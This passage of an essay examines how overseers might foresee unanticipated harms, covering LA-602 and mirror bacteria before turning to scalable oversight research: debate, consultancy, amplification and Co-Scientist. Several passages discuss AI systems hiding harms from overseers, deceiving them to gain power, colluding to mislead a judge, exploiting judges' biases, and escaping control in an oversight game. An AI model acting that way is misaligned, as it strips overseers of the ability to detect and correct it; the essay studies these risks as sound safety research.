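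safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy produced by reactions

The reaction dies out if the air loses more energy than it gains. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained stayed above one at every temperature considered, but it fell as the air became hotter. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Reactions about 60 percent more productive than assumed would have removed that margin.

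Two further considerations made the result more reassuring. A bomb would have to heat more than a thousand cubic metres of air to that temperature, far more than any bomb then under consideration could heat. In so large a volume, the electrons would also lose additional energy through collisions with light. In their summary, the physicists concluded that a chain reaction in air was impossible.

The report ended more cautiously, concluding only that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. It did not exclude a "distant" possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way than the one analysed. It added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations."

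More discussion could have exposed an arithmetical mistake or suggested another reaction to check. The physicists had already considered one such possibility, that heat from an explosion over the sea would fill the air with steam and so add hydrogen nuclei to the mixture. But they could not have learned how readily nitrogen nuclei react by discussing it. They used an upper limit in place of a measurement, which they could do because they had a specific harm in mind and knew enough physics to work out the worst value the unknown quantity could take. Nobody in 1930 had thought of ozone loss from refrigerants, so nobody could set a limit on it.

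No later test, including Bravo, ignited the atmosphere. This agrees with LA-602 but does not test its narrowest margin, a factor of 1.6, because no bomb has heated a large volume of air to anything like 100 billion degrees. Bravo does suggest some caution about that margin, because eight years after LA-602, scientists at the same laboratory underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of more than two. Their prediction was a best estimate, whereas the figure in LA-602 was deliberately pessimistic. But the margin is reassuring only if its assumptions were as pessimistic as the physicists believed, and the argument could still contain an unnoticed mistake.

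### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making one unless convincing evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought the ability to make it was probably at least a decade away.

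Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life. One of them, Kate Adamala, who builds artificial cells at the University of Minnesota, stopped this research because of the risk. Until then, researchers had mostly seen mirror biology as an interesting scientific problem with possible uses in medicine. The group wrote that its members had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

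*Wired* magazine had already discussed the possibility of a catastrophe in 2010. But for most of the following years, no broad group of specialists had examined it closely enough to say whether it was realistic, so a laboratory could reasonably go on treating it as speculation.

The joint review included immunologists, plant scientists, ecologists, biosecurity specialists and researchers who build artificial cells, whose fields seldom meet. A researcher who builds cells can judge how close mirror life might be, but may assume that the immune system would deal with an infection. An immunologist can examine that assumption, but would not usually have reason to consider an organism that does not exist. An ecologist can similarly examine whether natural enemies would keep mirror bacteria in check. The group concluded that many of these protections might fail against mirror bacteria because they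 depend on the shapes of molecules. It feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could not rule out spread across many ecosystems.

Logicians call a claim *distributed knowledge* if it follows from what a group's members know collectively, even if no single member knows it. If the warning is right, much of what the review added was distributed knowledge. One specialist might know that a particular protection could fail but suppose that another would be enough. Together, the group could ask whether several would fail at once. Its members relied mainly on existing research, so the possibility of serious harm could have been derived well before 2024. They still had to explain their fields to each other and work out the consequences, which the formal definition takes for granted.

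The case for calling the harm itself derivable is weaker. Scientists tested Molina and Rowland's argument by measuring chlorine and ozone in the stratosphere, but nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. Some biologists consider the danger too remote or uncertain to justify restrictions now. The number of signatures does not settle this, because people who remain unconvinced do not usually sign a warning. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and the group did not want to stop such work. Those experiments could strengthen or weaken parts of the argument, but directly testing whether a living mirror bacterium would spread in the wild would require someone to make the organism and release it.

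## Drawing out what the model already knows

An overseer needs a way to draw out what the AI system knows, rather than new science, to uncover a harm that the system withheld or that nobody asked about. Asking direct questions is the obvious way, but it works only if the overseer knows what to ask.

### Questions that overseers do not think of

The 2022 discussion that sorted harms by what an AI system intends and foresees began with an argument by John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, that overseers could read all of a system's thoughts and still miss a catastrophe, because the system might not be thinking about people at all. He compared this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which in his account died out because people were building nearby. Someone who read the builders' minds would have learned almost nothing about flowers, because the builders were thinking about construction. To warn of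 a catastrophe like this, an overseer would have to predict the effects of a very complicated plan without help from the system's thoughts.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that catastrophes of this kind were much less likely than ones involving deception. People will try to notice if an AI system is gaining power over them. If they fail, the most obvious explanation is that the system kept them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they can see. He also suggested asking the system, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the outcome of the action it had just proposed. He expected a system powerful enough to kill everyone by accident could easily answer this, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

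Wentworth doubted that the questions would work. Large organisations might never ask them. A broad question also shares two weaknesses with the refrigerant panel. The reply may not reflect the system's own predictions, which nobody knows how to train it to report, and people may never notice some of the effects they would hate. To ask narrower questions, people would have to know what to ask. They could ask the system for suggestions, but they would lack the knowledge to judge its answer.

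He illustrated this with a policy dispute between himself and a group of much less able protesters. He would find the one or two officials who make the decision and talk to them, while the protesters demonstrated somewhere else. He would not need to deceive the protesters, because they would not be watching those conversations.

Another participant defended Shlegeris's view, arguing that while people can still switch an AI system off, it has to reject simple plans that would alarm them, such as openly asking for more resources, and choose harder plans that would not. That choice depends on what people would notice. Wentworth replied that most people never weigh up whether they could get away with murder because they never consider committing it. An AI system could similarly never consider actions that people obviously punish. Its remaining options would still include harms that people would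 not recognise until much later, and it would have no reason to treat these differently from harmless actions.

The argument that harm requires deception is strongest when people would resist the harm if they saw it coming. An AI system that tries to take power has to deal with opponents, but a refrigerant's breakdown products can spread through farm soil for decades without anyone trying to stop them, as CFCs spread through the atmosphere. So even if Shlegeris is right about takeovers, Wentworth's point about questions still applies to ordinary side effects.

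His objection is weaker if the overseer does not have to choose the questions. In the same discussion, someone suggested training an AI system to criticise proposals, with a reward of one if its criticism made people unhappy with the proposal and zero otherwise. People would not need to know in advance what the criticism would be about. But the critic would also be rewarded for making good proposals look bad, so someone has to answer it, as an opponent does in debate.

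### An opponent who chooses what to raise

In a debate, the debaters choose which issues the judge hears before giving a verdict. Suppose the panel is about to approve the invented refrigerant without having considered how it might affect crops. The panel gives a second copy of the AI system, the critic, access to the records of the first copy, the designer. The critic earns a reward if the panel refuses approval, and the designer earns one if the panel approves.

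The critic opens with an acid that the panel had not considered, which forms when a small part of the leaked fluid breaks down. It claims that the acid will collect in farm soil and stunt wheat. The designer replies that the amounts are too small to matter. The critic then points to an estimate that the designer made while comparing four million molecules but never included in the file. The estimate was that after twenty years of leaks, the acid would cut wheat harvests in rainy districts by 8 percent. The designer objects that this was a rough figure based on a related acid.

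The panel can now check whether the estimate is in the records and whether the two acids are similar enough for the comparison to be informative. A chemist on the panel finds the estimate and judges the acids to be closely related. The panel withholds approval and orders a test on wheat.

Nobody on the panel had to think of crops. The critic raised them because, of all the objections it could make, this one gave it the best chance of winning. Debate also saves time. The panel might eventually have found the estimate itself, but it could not have read the records on four million molecules in six months. Shlegeris has elsewhere described saving time as the main use of scalable oversight, because people could understand most AI actions if they had unlimited time for each one.

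However, the critic is rewarded for persuading the panel, not for how much harm it reveals. If a small risk of poisoning would alarm the panel more than a complicated argument about harvests, the critic has a reason to mention only the poisoning.

Now suppose that the designer never made the estimate and that neither copy has connected the acid with crops. The critic has the same reward as before, but the best objection it finds is that nobody has measured how fast the refrigerant breaks down in cold air. The designer shows that the refrigerant remains acceptable even at the worst plausible rate, the chemist confirms the calculation, and the panel approves. The panel might even be reassured that a determined critic never mentioned crops. The critic might have worked out the connection while preparing its case, but debaters can share what they know in a debate without discovering anything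 like this.

### Experiments with a text the judge cannot read

Researchers usually test debate by giving a judge a question with two possible answers and counting how often the judge picks the right one. They often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time.

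Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran such a test with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from its debating team. The questions concerned science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Each round revealed at most about 1.8 percent of an average story. The judge decided when to stop, and received a score of

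log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. By this rule, going from 70 to 80 percent confidence in the right answer was worth almost four extra rounds.

Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate and consultancy gave similar results. In 46 percent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the debater on the correct side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, despite having the whole story in front of them and competing for a place on a leaderboard. This is especially relevant to unforeseen harm, because an opponent with access to the relevant fact may still fail to raise it.

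In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Judges tended to agree more with stronger consultants, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Because the consultants argued for wrong answers as well as right ones, more skilled consultants made the judges less accurate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used language models in every role and drew 128 questions from each of nine sets. For three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. The other six covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, difficult science, mathematics, logic and questions about images, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy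 on every set, but Kenton and colleagues caution that this is a low bar, because their consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate also clearly beat a judge answering alone, which is a harder test, when there was a hidden article, but otherwise it gave a small advantage or none. Judges who could read the article did at least as well as judges who followed a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use such a system. In consultancy, judges were as easily convinced when the AI chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

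Like the early trial with handwritten digits, experiments with a hidden text measure how well a debater conveys knowledge to a judge, because the text already states or implies the answer. The results are useful evidence about harms that are already on record, such as the one in the designer's crop estimate. But every question could be answered from the text, so the results cannot show whether debate would reveal a harm that is missing from the records.

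### Experiments in which the judge sees everything

Tasks in mathematics, coding and logic depart from this pattern when the judge has the same materials as the debaters. The debaters then have an advantage because they can do more with those materials. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. A critic then assessed the answer and was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

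The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own, based on a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in percentage points | Judges who did their own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
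| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs to compare. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The critics'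 own mistakes were mostly failures to notice real faults, and they seldom invented false ones.

This is closer to the panel's situation than a debate about a hidden story. A judge who reads a faulty program does not know which input will make it fail, and a good critic can supply one. The fault is derivable because everything needed to find it is visible. But the critic reached its verdict before the exchange began, and removing the rebuttals changed at most 6 percent of the judge's decisions in the three successful pairs. Most of the benefit therefore came from the critic's own reading of the answer, which it gave the judge in its opening statement. The panel could first test a critic on old safety files with known faults, to see whether it finds more faults than the panel does and whether panel members check its claims.

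Debate also helped people in a study of 507 participants that used no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, including mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three short turns each. Among people who read a debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

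The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50 percent. The judges began below that level partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. The debaters had no document to quote from, but they had probably learned about subjects such as mirror life in training. So this study also mostly measures the transfer of knowledge, which here came from the model's training.

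Language models were less reliable judges than the human panel. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. For most of the other models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who replaces the human panel with a cheap model could therefore lose the benefit of debate or make the decisions worse.

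In nearly all these studies, the judge did not have to consider whether a more important question was missing, which was the problem that worried Wentworth. The experimenters supplied the question and the possible answers, one of which they knew to be correct. In the programming and logic tasks, the critic had to find the fault itself, but those tasks have strict rules for what counts as a fault, and nobody can write such rules for everything a refrigerant might do to the world.

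### A wider gap between judge and debaters

All these results depend on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts how often one player will beat another. The overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where *D* is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and at a disadvantage of 400 points it wins about one game in eleven.

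Engels and colleagues had language models play four games that stand for oversight problems. The games involved judging a debate to find the truth, finding a hidden fault in a program, identifying a secret killer among a group of players, and keeping an AI system from escaping in a role-played story. For each game, they worked out how a model's skill depended on its general ability, measured by a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer.

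They then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one 400 points above it in general ability, if it could work through a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. The chain fails if any link fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. For example, a chain of five links that each succeed 90 percent of the time succeeds only 59 percent of the time. With the best number of links, the estimated success rate was 9.4 percent for the escape story, 10.0 percent for the faulty program, 13.5 percent for the secret killer and 51.7 percent for debate. Success rates generally fell further as the gap in ability widened.

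Debate looks much safer than the other games because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400 points, debate did less than two percentage points better than a coin toss. This result is also an extrapolation, since the models in the study covered a range of only about 270 points in general ability. The researchers used just 20 questions from each set in the debate game. They also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, though more advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

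A more encouraging result came from questions about common misconceptions, where judges improved with general ability but more capable debaters were no better at winning them over. This suggests that developers could gain by improving judges. But a human panel can improve only slowly, so it would fall further behind with each new generation of debaters unless it had AI help it could trust.

### Judges who already have an opinion

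A panel that first reads a long argument for safety may make up its mind before it hears any criticism. People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and they tend to trust answers that come from a machine. Both habits affect an overseer who knows what the AI system recommends and believes the system is usually right.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions much better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation than skilful questioning for some of this success. On questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants could have done well by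 giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That approach stops helping once the model knows everything they know, and people cannot use it to catch errors in a field that is new to them.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own tests, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. In one, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In the other test, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The refrigerant panel might also become more confident in a wrong answer if it looked up the file's claims and found many of them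 confirmed.

A debate can also strengthen a judge's existing opinion. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic before it judged. After the debate, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 percent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 4 to 20 percent, so the effect depends on the judge as well as the method.

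Debaters who know their judge may also argue more effectively. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy with five kinds of judge. The best result, 78.5 percent, came from language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, when the debaters knew whom each judge was playing. This knowledge can help the debater with the better case persuade a sceptic, but it would be just as useful to a debater who wanted to exploit a judge's prejudices.

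How a panel of nine combines its members' opinions also matters. When Carro and colleagues pooled the separate verdicts of people who had read debates, giving more weight to confident verdicts, the groups were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent before the debates. Discussion after a debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63 percent before they talked and 62 percent afterwards. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed with seven judges drawn from different models. The refrigerant panel has an advantage here because its members come from different fields, but it would be sensible for them to write down their verdicts before discussing them.

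## Whether deliberation produces new foresight

The critic in the refrigerant debate won because the designer had already estimated the damage to wheat. Without that estimate, someone would have had to work out the damage from other facts, such as how fast the acid builds up in soil and what dose stunts the plants. Debate and amplification might help with this, since both organise a great deal of reasoning. But a debate usually combines an exchange of arguments with extra computing, and sometimes with new facts, and any of these could lead to a discovery.

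### What debate could settle in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their length. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's length, such as the square or the cube. For a problem 100 symbols long, the square is 10,000 steps, whereas trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 31 digits. Polynomial time therefore roughly describes work that someone could finish in practice.

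*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so even one with little memory may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Most computer scientists believe, but nobody has proved, that PSPACE contains many problems that no polynomial-time method can solve.

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two AI systems that play perfectly. The judge alone can solve only polynomial-time problems. If one system may propose a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second system may object, the judge can find out whether some proposal survives every objection. Each extra turn lets the judge settle a more complicated question of this kind, and a polynomial number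 of turns is enough for all of PSPACE.

Debate can let a judge reject a false count of prime numbers without checking every number. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The debater must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to the false total, so at least one of them is false, and the opponent picks it out. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore reject the original claim after some addition and one test.

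The same method works for a long simulation. If the debaters disagree about the state of the air after forty years, one states what it was after twenty, and the other chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only if each step has one correct result. If chance plays a part, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open, and it matters for refrigerants because leaks and weather both involve chance.

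The theorem shows that a weak judge can recognise the right answer, but not how the debaters find it. It assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they have worked out every consequence of the available facts before they speak. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this assumption too strong. Chen and colleagues also doubt that real debaters would be equally able, or that one of them would be truthful.

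Later protocols require less work from the participants. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras give rules under which an honest debater can win with limited computing. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the method covers fewer problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of queries.

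None of these results shows that debaters can identify a consequence they cannot work out themselves. A real debater, unlike a perfect one, would not raise a harm that follows from the refrigerant file but would take thirty years to compute.

### Amplification as a large computation

Amplification comes closer to describing how the derivation might be done. The person makes only small judgements about how to split a question or combine the answers. If each question is split into ten smaller ones, six levels of splitting produce a million questions at the bottom. Irving and colleagues point out that splitting to a polynomial depth also reaches PSPACE, so in theory amplification can settle the same problems as debate.

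Each new model learns to give the combined answers directly, so the system does not have to work through all these questions each time. Christiano and colleagues expect that, if the training succeeds, the final model will approximate the work of an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

Their example of a transit system shows how such a team might come across an unforeseen harm. To compare two designs, the person asks about usefulness and cost, and requests a search for risks that deserve closer study. The question about cost leads to questions about construction, landscape and social effects. For the refrigerant, someone could ask where each breakdown product ends up. One answer is farm soil, which leads to questions about how much collects there, what grows there and what dose harms those plants. Nobody has to suspect crop damage at the start, but if the person or the model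 leaves soil off the list, the later questions never arise.

Debate may have an advantage over amplification when there are very many possible questions. Irving and colleagues note that a debater can go straight to the one objection that matters, whereas ordinary amplification relies on a person, or a model imitating one, to produce the useful questions. They suggest training the questioner to expose inconsistencies, which would make amplification more like debate.

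The 2018 experiments on amplification provide modest evidence that a model can learn to derive answers that nobody has given it. In a task about distances in a network, the system could look up whether two points were directly connected, but it was never given a correct distance. It needed about 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of questions with correct answers. The system derived the distances from the connections, but it had a complete list of them. If the experimenters had deleted a connection at random, splitting questions would not have revealed which one was missing.

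Mistakes in the small judgements can also spread. Chen and colleagues describe a proof by other researchers that if a conclusion depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, someone has to check them all. They prefer conclusions that would survive a few wrong answers, especially when those answers come from people. An argument that a substance does harm often lacks this protection because every step must be correct, but it may be short enough for a panel to check completely.

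### What reasoning cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on what any of these methods can discover. Its measure of what one thing reveals about another is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the second after someone learns the first. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose that *X* is the available data, *Y* is the outcome of interest and *t* is any way of processing the data. The *data-processing inequality* states that

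*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Processing can preserve or lose information about the outcome, but it can't add any. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can make calculations manageable and reduce noise, but cannot replace missing data.

A debate's transcript is produced from the file, what the models learned in training and random choices during the debate, so it cannot contain more information about crop damage than these do. A panel could still learn a lot from the debate, because a language model has learned from far more material than any panel could read.

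The inequality also ignores limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. In the standard theory, the messages contain as much information before decryption as after, because someone with unlimited computing power could read them at once. To anyone else, the encrypted text is almost useless. The paper therefore defines *usable information* as how much the data improves an observer's best predictions, given the prediction methods available to that observer. By this measure, decryption creates information even though it adds no facts about the world.

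*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to what a learner with limited computing power can gain from data. AlphaZero, an AI system for board games, received only the rules and learned to play better than any person. The rules already determined which moves were good, but nobody could have identified those moves just by reading the rules. Mathematicians do something similar when they derive a theorem from axioms.

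Finzi and colleagues also describe data that look random to any practical observer, although a simple rule produced them. Some harms could likewise follow from known facts even though no feasible computation would find them. With chaotic systems such as the weather, an observer can at least learn how often each kind of state occurs, but cannot predict the exact state far ahead. The refrigerant panel might therefore learn that rain will carry the acid into certain soils in most decades, without knowing in which years.

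### An example with two known facts and one unknown

A small example shows the difference between combining facts and lacking one. Suppose the refrigerant's breakdown product comes in two forms, one that stunts crops only in clay soil and one that stunts them only in sandy soil. Let *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, with *a* standing for the form and *b* for the soil, labeled so that crops suffer when *a* and *b* differ. The harm is then *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

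One AI system has information about the form, and another has information about the soil. Each assigns equal probability to the two possible values of the fact it lacks, so it has only a 50 percent chance of predicting the harm correctly. Neither fact is informative about the harm by itself, but the systems can predict it with certainty by combining them, because the two facts together determine whether the harm occurs.

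Now suppose the product may contain a microbe that converts each form of the product into the other. Let *c* be 1 if the microbe is present and 0 if it is absent, with equal probability. The harm is then *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*, and nobody has measured *c*.

| What the reasoner knows | Chance of a correct prediction without the microbe | Chance when the microbe matters |
|---|---|---|
| The form or the soil | 50% | 50% |
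| The form and the soil | 100% | 50% |
| Only whether the microbe is present | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Even if the two systems debate for a year, the chance will still be 50 percent, because what they write depends only on *a*, *b* and their own random choices, which are all unconnected to *c*. Xu and colleagues prove that data independent of an outcome contain no usable information about it, whatever methods the observer has. A soil test settles the question only for someone who has also put the other two facts together, so reasoning and measurement help here only when combined.

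Real unknowns are seldom so evenly balanced. If similar soils suggest only a 10 percent chance of finding the microbe, combining the form and the soil gives a prediction that is right 90 percent of the time. The panel would have learned a lot by deliberating but would still face a considerable risk.

A debater could also admit ignorance by showing that the prediction reverses if the microbe is present, and the panel could then order a soil test. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, but they add that debate becomes useless if debaters can always win this way. A debater can make this argument about the microbe only if someone has thought of it. If nobody has, the panel will treat *a* XOR *b* as the whole answer and be certain of a prediction that is wrong half the time.

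### How much of the gain comes from argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether models that discuss a question do better than models that only vote. The debate was cooperative, with no judge to persuade. Five copies of a model answered a question separately, then each saw answers from other copies and could change its own. After two, three or five rounds of this, they took the majority answer as final. They compared it with a majority vote on the copies' answers before any discussion.

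The seven question sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, everyday situations and people's preferences between responses. The table gives average accuracy for two small models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

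On average, voting produced the whole gain, and discussion then lost part of it. The difference was largest in arithmetic, where the first model scored 99 percent by voting and 76 percent after two rounds of discussion in which every copy saw all the others' answers. All the copies had the same training and the same question, so none had a fact that the others lacked. The gain came from the extra computation of making five attempts instead of one.

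Choi and colleagues explain the result with a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In their model, a copy treats each answer it sees as a vote and becomes slightly more inclined to give that answer. An urn behaves in the same way. Start with three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for wrong ones. Draw one at random, then return it with another of the same colour. The share of white balls rises to 4/6 with probability 3/5 and falls to 3/6 with probability 2/5. The expected share is

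(3/5 × 4/6) + (2/5 × 3/6) = 3/5

which is where it began. Individual discussions may drift towards the truth or away from it, but on average they go nowhere. Voting does help. If five copies each have a 60 percent chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time.

The main reason to expect argument to help is that a good reason can be more convincing than a bad one, and this model leaves that out. If the copies respond only to how many others chose an answer, they cannot benefit from a proof. Choi and colleagues explored this with an artificial rule under which any copy that reached the right answer kept it. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50 to about 68 percent. Nobody could use the rule in practice, because it requires someone to know the answer already, but the result suggests how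 much discussion might achieve if participants could recognise a correct argument. The refrigerant panel could recognise correct arguments about some derivable harms, for example by checking whether one published number is larger than another.

Voting is also a poor way to find a rare insight. If one copy in fifty connects the acid with wheat, the idea loses 49 to 1. A panel used for foresight should collect and check every distinct warning, even if only one copy produced it.

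The experiments gave one sign that variety helps. Choi and colleagues told copies of a model to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On medical questions, their accuracy was 84 percent with debate and 82 percent with voting. The gap is small. Specialists with different knowledge might gain more, as in the XOR example, but this experiment could not test that because the same model played every role. The models were also small and are now old, although a larger one gave similar results on two question sets.

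### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is a more direct test, because it proposes ideas that nobody has written down and laboratories have checked some of them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Given a research goal, some copies of the Gemini 2.0 model search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise the hypotheses as a peer reviewer would. The hypotheses then compete in pairs in a tournament. A simulated debate decides each contest, and the results give every hypothesis an Elo rating. Other copies combine and revise the leading hypotheses, which go back into the tournament.

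Co-Scientist's ratings of its own output rose with computing time across 203 research goals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a tournament of this kind may favour ideas that persuade the judge over ideas that are true. On eleven of the goals, human experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other models. Its average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

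The laboratory results are stronger evidence. Researchers asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its thirty leading candidates, and three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. That success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs chosen by oncologists alone would succeed. Earlier evidence also supported some of the candidates, one of which had already been through a clinical trial in patients with the disease.

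In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, a very low concentration, while halving the growth of non-leukaemia comparison cells took 180 nanomolar. But two other types of leukaemia cell took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that worked on them would already harm the comparison cells. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like these show only that the system produced candidates that had some success in laboratory dishes under expert guidance.

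In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of the system's proposed biological targets. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

Co-Scientist also reproduced a discovery before it was published. Researchers at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. In two days, the system gave this explanation as its leading hypothesis. However, the same group had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and according to *New Scientist* the system had access to that paper. José Penadés, one of the researchers, told the magazine that all the parts of the explanation had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

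On that account, an AI system derived the mechanism. It is less clear that debate was responsible. Gottweis and colleagues report that a debate format improved the ranking of hypotheses, that repeated revision made the hypotheses better, and that web search kept the reviewers from approving ideas that were new but implausible. The system used a great deal of computing to combine facts from the literature. Debate helped decide which ideas deserved attention, but it could not show that KIRA6 would work and the other two drugs would fail, because all three had survived the same tournament and expert selection. The researchers needed new observations to tell them apart.

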